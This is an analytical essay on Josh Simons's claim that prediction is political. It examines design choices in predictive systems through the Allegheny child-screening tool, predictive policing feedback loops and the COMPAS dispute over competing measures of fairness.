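# Josh Simons's argument that prediction and machine learning are political

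## What Simons means by calling prediction political

Josh Simons is a British political theorist and former Labour minister who argues that prediction is political. He writes about machine learning, in which computers find patterns in past cases and use them to predict new ones. He made the argument first in his 2021 Harvard dissertation and then in a 2023 book from Princeton University Press, both titled *Algorithms for the People*. From 2018 to 2022 he was a visiting research scientist on Facebook's Responsible AI team, where, according to the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, he helped the company introduce procedures for building machine learning systems responsibly. He then ran the think tank Labour Together and sat in Parliament for Makerfield from July 2024 to May 2026. He held junior ministerial posts from September 2025 to March 2026, later taking responsibility for digital ID.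 He resigned as a minister after the press reported that Labour Together had commissioned an investigation into journalists while he was its director. The prime minister's adviser on standards found no basis for advising that he had breached the Ministerial Code.

According to the book's abstract, prediction is political because human choices about how to design and use predictive tools shape their effects. Its examples are police forces deciding where to send officers, judges deciding whom to release on bail, welfare agencies deciding which children are at risk, and Facebook and Google ranking what people see. Simons is arguing against the hope, held by many advocates of the technology, that a computer will take prejudice and error out of decisions and treat everyone consistently (Simons and Frankel 2022). That paper, *A More Equal Future?*, draws on the book and contains the clearest worked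 example of his argument.

### How a predictive system is built

A predictive system consists of a statistical model that estimates an unknown outcome and the rules and people that turn the estimate into a decision. In Simons and Frankel's hypothetical example, a social media company wants software to choose which job advertisements each user sees.

The company's engineers first need a target, the measurable outcome the model will predict. They pick clicks because the company makes its money from advertisements that interest people. They could have picked something else, such as whether a user applies for the job or gets it. A click is only a proxy for interest, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure.

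The model then learns from training data, which are records of past cases. On this platform, women have clicked more on ads for short-term service and administrative jobs, and men more on ads for longer-term blue-collar jobs with higher average pay. A model that predicts clicks well will reproduce that pattern, even though the company did not create it. Arif (2023), in *Book Review*, regards this dependence on the past as the book's most important insight, because a system that uses history as a guide to the future can keep a society in the status quo.

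The engineers must also choose the variables, the facts about each user that the model may take into account. Training then weights these inputs so that together they match the target as closely as possible (McQuillan 2018, *People's Councils for Ethical Machine Learning*). Leaving gender out to keep the model neutral does little good if other facts in a user's profile correlate with gender, and in the example the engineers find that including gender narrows the gap between men and women most.

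Someone also has to decide what counts as success, because "as closely as possible" doesn't specify a measure. The engineers might measure the share of clicks predicted correctly, or revenue, or the difference in average pay between the jobs shown to women and to men. The model that does best on one of these measures may not do best on the others.

Many systems also need a threshold, the score above which an institution treats a case differently. Where to set it depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the model gives each case a reliable probability *p* of the bad outcome, wrongly flagging a case does harm *a*, and missing a real one does harm *b*. The expected harm of flagging is (1 − *p*) × *a*, and the expected harm of doing nothing is *p* × *b*. An institution that wants to minimize expected harm should flag a case whenever *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If a miss is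 nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. The number of people flagged may differ enormously between these thresholds, even with the same model and data.

Finally, somebody decides how the score is used. The advertising system acts on it automatically. Elsewhere staff may override it, as they can in the child protection office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit of that office's screening tool, examines how design choices can work as policy decisions. Where a system keeps learning, its decisions also produce its next training data, which creates a feedback loop. Women see advertisements for lower-paid jobs and click on some of them, and the clicks become new evidence that they want these jobs.

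### The argument as premises

With the choices laid out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Anyone who builds a predictive system has to make choices of this kind.
2. Data and mathematics do not settle those choices.
3. The choices favour some people's interests and values over others', and over time they shape who holds power.
4. Choices that do this are political.

It follows that building and using a predictive system is political. The premises are not equally secure.

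The first is hard to deny, because it requires only that alternatives exist, whether or not the engineer thinks about them. Someone who leaves a threshold at the software's default of 50% has still treated a false alarm and a miss as equally bad.

The second claim is true only of some choices. Once a company has decided to maximise clicks and has set how much each kind of error matters, the best threshold can be calculated, and if two engineers disagree about it, at least one has made a mistake. But the data cannot determine the goal or the relative importance of the errors. Nobody can train a model of this kind without a target, and choosing a target means putting some goal, well or badly, into measurable form. A sceptic could still say that the politics lies in the goal and not in the prediction, but the two are very hard to separate in practice.

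The argument depends most on its third premise, which makes two empirical claims. The first is that some people do better and others worse than they would under another system the institution could have built, which is plainly true in the job example. The second is that these effects last and add up to differences in power. Simons and Frankel support this with a longer chain of steps. Women who see worse jobs earn less and have poorer access to benefits such as healthcare. These burdens compound until the city divides into the advantaged and the disadvantaged. The disadvantaged vote less and take less part in public debate, and local decisions then go against them. Each step is plausible, but Simons and Frankel ask the reader to suppose the chain and do not trace it through an actual city. For real systems, they cite research on hiring software that appears to discard the CVs of women and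 racial minorities, and Safiya Noble's work on prejudice in Google's search results. This is evidence of unequal treatment, but how far such treatment leads to unequal power has to be shown case by case.

Others share the general idea behind the premise. The economist Maximilian Kasy holds that the basic conflicts over AI are among humans with different interests. Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction*, calls this view "almost self-evidently correct."

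The fourth premise defines "political." According to *Josh Simons*, a Berkman Klein Center profile from his doctoral years, the choices that machine learning requires are political because they leave some people better off and others worse off, and in the long run affect who holds power. This definition doesn't require a government to be involved. Simons needs a definition this broad because two of his main examples, Facebook and Google, are private companies. Someone who uses "political" only for what states and parties do will accept the first three premises and reject the conclusion, but that disagreement will mostly be about what the word means.

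### The two sides of this political character

Simons does not think all of this is bad. Lily Hu, reviewing the book in Boston Review (2024), separates two aspects of what Simons calls the "political character" of algorithmic decisions. The familiar one is that technical choices can entrench or introduce inequality. The other is that institutions building these systems have to state what they are trying to do, which exposes disagreements about "previously implicit or ignored values, goals, and priorities".

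Discrimination illustrates this best. When a manager turns down a candidate, nobody can look into the manager's mind to see whether gender played a part. Simons and Frankel argue that because of this opacity, societies have not had to work out what makes discrimination wrong. It could be wrong because gender is irrelevant to the decision, or because such decisions keep women in a weaker position. The engineers in the job example have to choose between these answers, since they should keep gender out of the model if the first is right but should probably include it if the second is.

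This hopeful side fits awkwardly with another of Simons's claims, that machine learning "both amplifies and obscures" the power of the institutions that use it (p. 29, quoted in Thomas Klikauer's *Review of Josh Simons' Book "Algorithms for the People"*). Simons argues that machine learning amplifies power through scale and speed, because one design decision can affect millions or even billions of people very quickly. It obscures power because the reasons for the decision take a technical, quantitative form and carry what he calls a "veil of scientific authority". An earlier profile, New America's *Joshua Simons*, likewise describes the politics as hidden behind "formal blindness and technical impartiality".

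The same technology can both expose and hide disagreements, probably because it exposes them to some people and hides them from others. The engineers and managers who must choose a target see the disagreement, at least if they are paying attention. The woman who never sees the better job doesn't see the disagreement either, and she could not easily discover that anyone had made a choice. On this reading, exposure is an opportunity that somebody has to take, and Simons does call it an "opportunity".

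Hu accepts that the systems are political but doubts that they raise the stakes. She argues in Boston Review that child welfare decisions were just as consequential when caseworkers made them at their own discretion, and that contrasting political algorithms with a supposedly benign human past hides the politics of that past. This is a good objection to the claim that scale alone raises the stakes, at least where a public office handles the same calls with or without software. It is weaker against Facebook, whose machine learning distributes advertisements to 2.9 billion users, a job that no human staff ever did. Hu's point is also compatible with the four premises, and extends them to decisions made without computers.

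### Political, biased, value-laden, partisan

Simons and Frankel start from the work of Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology who argued in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" that technical things can embody arrangements of power. Winner distinguished technologies whose design happens to settle a dispute within a community from those that more or less require a certain political order, such as nuclear power with its need for industrial, scientific and military elites. Simons's claim is of the first kind. He and Frankel hold that the effects of machine learning depend on how people choose to design and use it, so the same techniques could serve a more equal society or a less equal one. Winner also insisted that a technology can have political effects nobody intended. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester that favoured large growers over small ones, though nobody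 had plotted this, and the job advertisements work in much the same way.

A model can therefore be political without being biased. In the usual technical sense, a biased model makes errors that lean in one direction. The model in the job example may predict the clicks of women and men equally well, but it still steers women towards lower pay. Correcting a biased model is often worth doing, but the corrected model will still have a target and a threshold.

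"Value-laden" is a wider term than "political". The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson has argued that values enter the inner workings of learning algorithms as well as their data and uses. Evidence alone never determines which hypothesis to accept, so designers must rely on other standards, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. This supports the second premise and extends it further into the engineering than the threshold example does. But a physicist deciding when to announce a new particle faces the same problem, and that decision shifts very little power between social groups. Simons therefore also needs the third premise to show that prediction is political and not just value-laden.

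Prediction can be political in Simons's sense without being partisan. Ben Green, who writes on technology and public policy, has urged data scientists to see themselves as political actors in the sense that their work affects how a society distributes benefits and burdens, whichever party they vote for. The two senses are easily confused. When Klikauer quotes Simons's remark that machine learning models prioritise some interests and values over others, he adds examples of his own, including "Donald Trump over Kamala Harris". Simons's argument does not depend on a model favouring any candidate. A ranking system that treated every candidate alike would still be political in his sense if it determined which subjects millions of citizens heard about.

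### Is a weather forecast political?

If every prediction involves choices, the claim that prediction is political may be too broad. People who forecast tomorrow's temperature choose where to place their instruments and which errors to minimise, so the first premise holds and the second partly holds. The third fails, or nearly fails, because a forecast that is two degrees out is wrong for everyone in town. There is also no feedback loop, since the forecast does not affect the temperature.

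The weather service might also issue storm warnings that close harbours. The threshold is again *a* / (*a* + *b*), and people will disagree about the values of *a* and *b*. A fishing crew that loses a day's catch with every false alarm has reason to want a higher threshold than the lifeboat volunteers do. If the service has few instruments along a poor stretch of coast, its warnings will be worse there. The physics is the same, but an institution is now using the prediction to decide what people may do.

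That suggests drawing the line by asking whether an institution uses the prediction to decide about people, and how much the decision matters to them. This seems better than asking whether it uses data on individuals to treat them differently. Phenomenal World's *The Politics of Machine Learning, pt. II* (2019) identifies that feature as common to the uses of machine learning, from hiring to bail. Requiring it would exclude the temperature forecast, but also the harbour and a police force that predicts crime by district and holds no data on any individual. Simons and Frankel grade cases in a similar way when they discuss regulation. They would place heavier duties on a company whose software shapes access to housing than on a website that recommends home furnishings, even if the underlying methods were identical.

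Taken literally, "prediction is political" is a stronger claim than the argument can support. The same is true of the bracketed "always" in Utrata's question about why machine learning is political, in *Is Facebook (and Google) a Public Utility?*, a podcast interview with Simons. The narrower claim, that prediction is political when institutions use it to make decisions that matter to people, is well supported and covers every example in the book's abstract. Simons and Frankel say that citizens should keep arguing about which inequalities threaten their standing as equals, so the boundary of the political will stay open to argument too.

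Klikauer complains that Simons promises "a political theory of machine learning" in the book's introduction but never fully develops it, which he says would take a book of its own. In the abstract of Simons's dissertation, the phrase means an account of what these technologies are, why they are political and how to regulate the institutions that deploy them, and the book does offer all of that. Stone even prefers Simons's approach to that of Mathias Risse's much broader *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, because it stays close to the economic, legal and technical features of particular systems. But Klikauer is right to the extent that the book has no general test for telling a political prediction from a harmless one, so readers have to work one out from the examples.

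## Child protection screening and the choices inside a risk score

Simons's main example from public welfare is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, software that helps hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports about children to investigate. His discussion draws on Virginia Eubanks, who wrote about the tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018). The county, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the tool since August 2016. Researchers have since obtained the model's weights and years of screening records, which makes it a good test of Simons's premises.

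### From phone call to score

Many of the calls come from professionals. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that among reports staff can choose not to investigate, 22% came from agencies, 17% from relatives, 13% from schools and about one in eight from anonymous callers.

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any report of abuse. The other reports, about 85% of those in that study, mostly allege neglect, such as inadequate housing, truancy or a parent's drug use. Staff can either "screen in" one of these reports, which sends an investigator to the family, or "screen out" the report and close it. Staff use the tool only when making these decisions.

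A call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the household in the county's data warehouse and runs the tool. For each child in the home, a model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The software turns these probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and reports a single result for the household, based on the highest score.

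According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), if the score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of a number, and the software defaults to screening in. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk" and the default is to screen out. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and there is no default. Supervisors can override the defaults and regularly do. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence a decision to remove a child.

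The tool was still in use in October 2026, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described it in the present tense on its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. In a paper accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues call version 3 the most recent.

### Predicting the agency's own decisions

The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which the county and the courts decide. The county wants to know which children are in danger and uses removal as a proxy, but a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home, and nobody may notice a child who is being hurt. If investigators have been quicker to recommend removal for some kinds of family, a model that predicts removal well will give those families higher scores, and those scores will count as accurate because they are judged against removals.

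The model is also trained only on reports that the county chose to investigate, so its data include no direct evidence of what an investigation would have led to for the families that staff screened out.

The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped this prediction because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. That was reasonable, since a hostile neighbour can report a family again, whereas removing a child takes a court order. Removal may well be the best proxy in the county's records, but the county has not consistently described it as a proxy. One county web page says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Another, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that it predicts future involvement in child welfare. A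 screener who believes the first description has reason to treat a score of 19 as a finding about the parents, while the second description makes the score sound more like a forecast of the office's workload.

### Who is visible in the data

The model draws on records of earlier child protection cases, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health services and births. Most of these records come from public agencies, so they show when a parent uses county services but probably not when a parent pays a private therapist or clinic.

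In their 2023 audit, the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that does statistical work, tested how much such records matter. They obtained the weights of the model in use in July 2021 and reports from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, close to the data the developers had used. Then they retrained the model without some of the records and compared the results.

Their main measure was the area under the curve, which the developers had also used. It gives the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed from home above one who stayed. A coin toss would score 0.5, and the full model scored 0.739. Removing either the juvenile probation data or the "ever-in" variables lowered the score to 0.737. The "ever-in" variables mark whether anyone in the household has ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits.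 Removing both, along with the behavioural health data, lowered the full model's score by less than 0.01.

These records are more common in reports on households with a Black member. Someone in the household had a juvenile probation record in 27% of those reports, compared with 9% of the others, and a jail record in 65%, compared with 40%. The auditors also found people in the data who were identical on every variable except whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. Scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had one, enough to raise a 15 to an 18 and change the default.

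This is good evidence for Simons's second premise, that data and mathematics do not settle the choices. If two models rank children almost equally well, but one permanently marks a household for a jail stay twenty years ago, accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either. Somebody has to choose on other grounds, or the choice will be made by accident. Something like such an accident happened with public benefit records, which the first version of the tool used and the second did not, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The ACLU attributes the omission to a change in data format.

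The "ever-in" variables seem to matter less than one might expect, though. For reports listing five or more people, the model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of households with a Black member and 30% of the others. Dropping these variables reduced the gap from 17.4 points to only 15.6. Other variables may carry much of the same information, or the underlying risks may differ between the groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that poverty itself causes maltreatment. If so, a poor family's higher score reflects both real danger and how much the county knows about the family, and researchers cannot use records of removals to separate the two. Abolishing the tool would not hide these records from screeners, who could look them up before 2016 and still can.

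The auditors recalculated scores for old reports, so they could not tell how staff acted on the scores or whether staff would have done better without them. By the time they published, the county had moved to version 3, though they believed several of the same design decisions still shaped it.

### Where to draw the line

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hotline receives 1,000 reports and that 100 of them would end in removal if the county investigated them all. The county can choose between two thresholds:

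| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Families flagged for investigation | 200 | 400 |
| Removal cases found | 60 | 85 |
| Removal cases missed | 40 | 15 |
| Other families investigated | 140 | 315 |

The lower threshold finds 25 more children but also sends investigators to 175 more families in which no removal would follow, raising the false positive rate from about 16% to 35%. Statistics alone can't determine which threshold is better. The lower one adds seven unnecessary investigations for each extra child it finds, so it is worth choosing only for someone who thinks missing a case is at least seven times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. A doctor who has treated injured children and a mother who has had an investigator go through her kitchen cupboards may honestly disagree about that ratio.

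The ratio can also change while the model stays the same. Since 2023 the county has offered families help such as transport and in-home support during an investigation. Before then, most services had to wait until it opened a case. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) counts 1,759 families who received this help in the 2024–25 fiscal year, 78% of whom avoided a case. If investigations bring real help, flagging a family by mistake does less harm, and a lower threshold becomes easier to defend. But the same plan estimates that federal benefit cuts could raise neglect reports by 20% to 30% within a year. With a fixed threshold and a similar mix of cases, the number of flagged families would rise by the same proportion. If the county could not hire more investigators, it would have to raise the threshold or shorten investigations,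 for reasons unrelated to how dangerous any home is.

A threshold affects decisions only through the rule attached to it. In Allegheny, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screening out a high-risk report requires a supervisor's explicit approval, but screening in a low-risk one does not. The county thus makes it easier to investigate too much than too little, treating a missed case as the worse mistake. It can also change the rules without changing the model's weights. In October 2019 it widened the low-risk default, which had covered reports that scored below 10 and in which every child was over 11, to cover those that scored 12 or less and in which every child was at least seven.

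The county also had to decide whose score triggers the default. The ACLU describes a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, but under the county's rule the teenager's score makes the whole family high-risk. When the auditors applied this rule to the old reports, it labelled 33% of households with a Black member high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The scores of individual children had been spread much more evenly, and Black households scored higher than other households of the same size. The rule is a policy about families, although it looks like a step in data processing. One can defend it on the grounds that a dangerous home is dangerous for every child in it, and that the county already required staff to assess all of them.

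### What changed after 2016

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed after the tool was introduced, although the audit alone might suggest that it would widen. They studied 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with scores of 18 or more, it shrank by 6 points, or 65%.

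They then looked at removals within three months, using abuse reports as a comparison group because the county must investigate those with or without a score. The gap in removals fell by 1.7 points, or about half, though this estimate is less certain and is significant only at the 10% level.

Staff also seem to have missed fewer serious cases after the tool was introduced. Among all reports involving Black children, the share that staff screened out and that were followed by a child entering foster care within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. For white children, it fell from 1.5% to 1.2%. Investigations that led to no foster placement became slightly less common overall but more common among high-risk reports. That increase is expected, since high-risk reports go to an investigator by default.

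These are the best figures available on the tool's effects, but Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built it under contract and still work with the county, as they disclose. The overall gap in screening narrowed sharply in 2016 and then partly widened again, although the narrowing lasted among high-risk reports. A more basic problem is that the study measures missed harm by later foster placement, which is very close to what the model is built to predict. Such an evaluation would not detect cases where the county removed children who were safe or left children who were not. Grimon and Mills partly avoid this problem in a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. They found that giving staff access to the score reduced hospital stays for child injuries, an outcome the agency does not decide. But that tool had no default, and only 4% of the children involved were Black.

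Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from after a later version took effect. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found that racial differences in the immediate decisions generally narrowed, while over the following 180 days some narrowed and others widened. They could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes that came with it, or say what would have happened without COVID-19.

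These findings fit rather well with Simons's view that a system's effects depend on how people design and use it, because Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the high-risk default, a rule that people could have written differently. The findings do count against the inference that a tool based on biased records must make treatment more unequal than before.

It is unclear whether the change was good for the families. The pattern suggests that the gap closed partly because staff investigated more white families at high risk of removal. That is welcome if investigations protect children, but if they mostly harm poor families, the same harm is just spread more evenly. Neither this study nor the audit follows families beyond child protection, so neither tests the last part of Simons's third premise, that unequal treatment eventually becomes unequal power.

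### The caseworker in the thought experiment

Simons also argues from an imagined case in which the tool displaces a caseworker who has "empathy" and "contextual knowledge" and is committed to learning about the history of racism in American welfare. Hu, a Yale philosopher who recounts the case in Boston Review, objects that this caseworker is too good to be a fair comparison, because real caseworkers have bad days, low pay and prejudices. The scholar Dorothy Roberts describes what the American child welfare system does to communities as "benevolent terror". Hu suggests that if Simons had started from Roberts's account, he would have imagined someone more like an unsympathetic police officer, and might have seen some benefit in limiting that officer's discretion.

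The factual evidence favours Hu. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the tool, staff were roughly 9 to 10 points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child with the same likelihood of later foster care. Afterwards the difference was 6 to 7 points. Among the 29 screeners they compared, several had very large racial gaps before 2016, and the spread between screeners was smaller afterwards. The county's favourite evidence against unaided judgment is weaker. The county says that screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk cases and close one in four of the highest-risk ones, but the model decides which cases count as high or low risk, so the comparison partly treats disagreement with a model staff had never seen as a mistake.

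Still, Simons's caseworker has some basis in evidence. During the tool's first year, a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which the screeners had not seen, more closely than the wrong scores they were shown. The screeners evidently knew something about these families that a wrong score did not override. Elsewhere in the book, Simons writes that democratic governance might ensure that such tools are used "to empower experienced staff and promote social equality". Hu points out that Simons leaves this possibility out of his discussion of Allegheny. The omission is unfortunate, because the possibility fits the evidence better than his thought experiment does.

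Eubanks worries, as Hu reports, that the algorithm will end up training caseworkers instead of supporting them. The evidence so far is mixed. Screeners' decisions moved closer to the model's predictions after 2016, and some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. But in an early study supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones and seldom changed a decision to match. The worry may become more serious with time, because in its 2024 paper Allegheny County Department of Human Services planned to give screeners tailored feedback on overrides that improve or weaken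 "performance". If performance means predicting removals, staff will learn to judge cases by the model's target as well as its scores.

Allegheny's experience also supports Hu's doubt that software raises the stakes of such decisions. In NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, says the county makes 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year. Somebody has to make them whether or not there is a score.

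Part of Simons's point about scale and speed still holds, in a different form. The stakes of each decision are no higher, but fewer people now shape more of the decisions, which changes who holds power. A prejudiced screener affects only the calls they take, while a badly chosen variable or default affects every call. It can also spread to other places, since largely the same team went on to build tools for Douglas County in Colorado and for Los Angeles County. The ACLU reports that by 2021, child welfare agencies in at least 11 states were using predictive tools. The same concentration makes the choices easier to inspect, as Hu would expect. The auditors could retrain the county's model without its jail records, which nobody can do with a screener.

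Hu concludes that the choice is among a range of human and machine systems, whereas the book tends to present it as a choice among models. This seems right, and the options go beyond choosing between software and human discretion. A county could show the score without a default, show each child's score separately, or keep the high-risk rule and drop the household maximum. When Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups in 2022 with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, one suggestion was to give families the money spent on such tools.

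## Crime prediction and the choice between measures of fairness

Simons writes about how police use predictions to direct patrols and how courts use them in bail decisions. His examples also include predicting reoffending for sentencing, according to Hu's review in Boston Review. Neither Hu nor Klikauer reports which products he discusses, but the best-studied are PredPol, which directs patrols, and COMPAS, which scores defendants.

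Both tools share a weakness with the Allegheny model because they too learn from official records. Nobody has a full list of crimes, so the tools use arrests and police reports instead. Klikauer quotes Simons as arguing that machine learning creates a "pernicious feedback loop" that "justifies more policing" (p. 56). Both phrases also appear in Cathy O'Neil's account of PredPol on the TED website, so Simons may be quoting O'Neil.

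### How patrols produce their own evidence

PredPol adapts software for predicting earthquakes. A burglary raises the predicted chance of another burglary nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. openDemocracy reports that officers get maps with red boxes marking where to expect crime hour by hour, and that police in Kent used the system from 2013 to 2018.

Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a year, but police have patrolled the north more heavily and made 60 arrests there and 40 in the south. A model trained on arrests will predict that 60% of offences will be in the north. If police divide their patrols in that proportion, they will make about 60 and 40 arrests again, and the model will look accurate. No one will ever be able to tell from the arrest data that the two districts have the same number of offences. If police instead send every patrol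 to the top-ranked district, all of next year's arrests will be in the north.

The loop can therefore preserve an old error or make it worse, depending on the rule for allocating patrols. Ensign and colleagues analyzed the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) and found that crimes reported by residents weaken it but do not remove it, and that police could correct for it by giving less weight to crimes they discover where they patrol heavily.

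In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated applying PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. They estimated from survey data that drug use was about equally common across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. According to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, the software would have sent officers back to communities they were already over-policing.

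Drug crime is close to the worst case, though, because drug users rarely report themselves, so the records mostly show where officers have been looking. Los Angeles used PredPol for property crime, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, and burglary victims often report the crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. In a randomised trial there, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared days when officers followed the algorithm's map with days when they followed a human analyst's, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and a trial of this kind can't rule out a feedback loop that builds up over years or a bias that the analysts share. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that every patrol algorithm makes policing more unequal. How far Simons's warning applies depends heavily on which crimes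 the model predicts.

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the Californian cities of Santa Cruz and Oakland then banned predictive policing. The British government has moved the other way. In August 2025, before Simons became a minister, its science department announced an initial £4 million for an interactive map, due by 2030, showing where crime is likely to happen in England and Wales. The announcement, *AI to Help Police Catch Criminals Before They Strike*, proposes combining data from police, councils and social services. The map would cover theft and knife crime but also antisocial behaviour, whose records depend much more on who complains and where officers are. The risk of a feedback loop may therefore vary between layers of the map.

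### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Humerick (2020) explains in *Reprogramming Fairness* that tools like it use factors such as age, employment history and criminal record. Private companies own the more sophisticated ones.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

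Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same thing for everyone. In ProPublica's data, 63% of the Black defendants the tool flagged went on to reoffend, compared with 59% of the white defendants it flagged. Kasy calls equality on this measure "predictive parity".

Both sides described the same scores correctly. An invented example shows how that can happen. In each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in their reoffending rates, which are 50% in the first and 20% in the second.

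| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, which was ProPublica's complaint.

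The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this is no accident. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then:

False positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

The formula can be derived by counting flags. The tool correctly flags a fraction *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*) / *v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the fraction who don't reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the rate. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups, only the first term can differ. In the example, it is 1 for the first group and ¼ for the second.

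The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate, or if the tool flags only people who would reoffend. Neither condition held for COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, and roughly four in ten of the people COMPAS flagged did not reoffend.

These reoffending rates count only people whom the police caught, so heavier policing of one group raises its *p*. Past sentences may raise it too. Laufer (2020), in *Compounding Injustice*, found evidence in Philadelphia court records that imprisonment makes later convictions more likely. Part of the conflict between the two measures may therefore come from earlier decisions by the same police and courts.

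### Who bears the errors

This result comes close to proving Simons's second premise, that data and mathematics do not settle the choices. Simons and Frankel write that for some tools there may be "no neutral option". A court using the invented tool has no neutral choice between these two measures, because it cannot equalise the false positive rates without giving up something else.

Suppose the court requires a false positive rate of 10% in both groups and still wants 60% of flagged people to be reoffenders. The formula implies that the tool could then flag only 15% of the first group's reoffenders, instead of 60%. That would spare 150 people a wrongful flag and leave 225 more reoffenders unflagged. Some of those reoffenders' victims would probably live in the same neighbourhoods as the people spared. The court can use the formula to calculate this trade-off, but not to decide whether to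 accept it.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson sees this dispute as another case where the evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. That seems right, but some answers may still be better than others. A moral argument may settle a question that mathematics leaves open. If one measure of fairness is correct, a court that chooses another has made a mistake, no matter how democratic its procedure is.

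The philosopher Brian Hedden makes an argument of this kind in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). In his example, people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%. It treats nobody unfairly, but if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, its false positive rates will usually differ between the rooms. Unequal false positive rates therefore can't be unfair in themselves. Of the measures Hedden considers, only calibration within groups remains a plausible requirement of fairness. Scores that predict reoffending are calibrated within groups if, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 70% reoffend.

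In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) add the practical objection that equalising error rates generally requires a different threshold for each group, so a judge would detain one defendant and release another who is just as dangerous. A group's error rate can also improve without helping anyone. If police arrested another 500 people from the first group for trivial offences, and the tool flagged none of them and none reoffended, the group's false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%, but the same 200 people would still be wrongly flagged.

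These arguments refute the claim that justice always requires equal false positive rates, but they give weaker support to the claim that calibration and a single threshold are enough. Hedden's coins are labelled correctly, whereas a score calibrated to arrests overstates the danger posed by people whom police watch more closely. A crude score can also be calibrated, as Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn. If a court scored defendants only by neighbourhood, its scores could be right on average while treating every cautious person on a dangerous street as dangerous.

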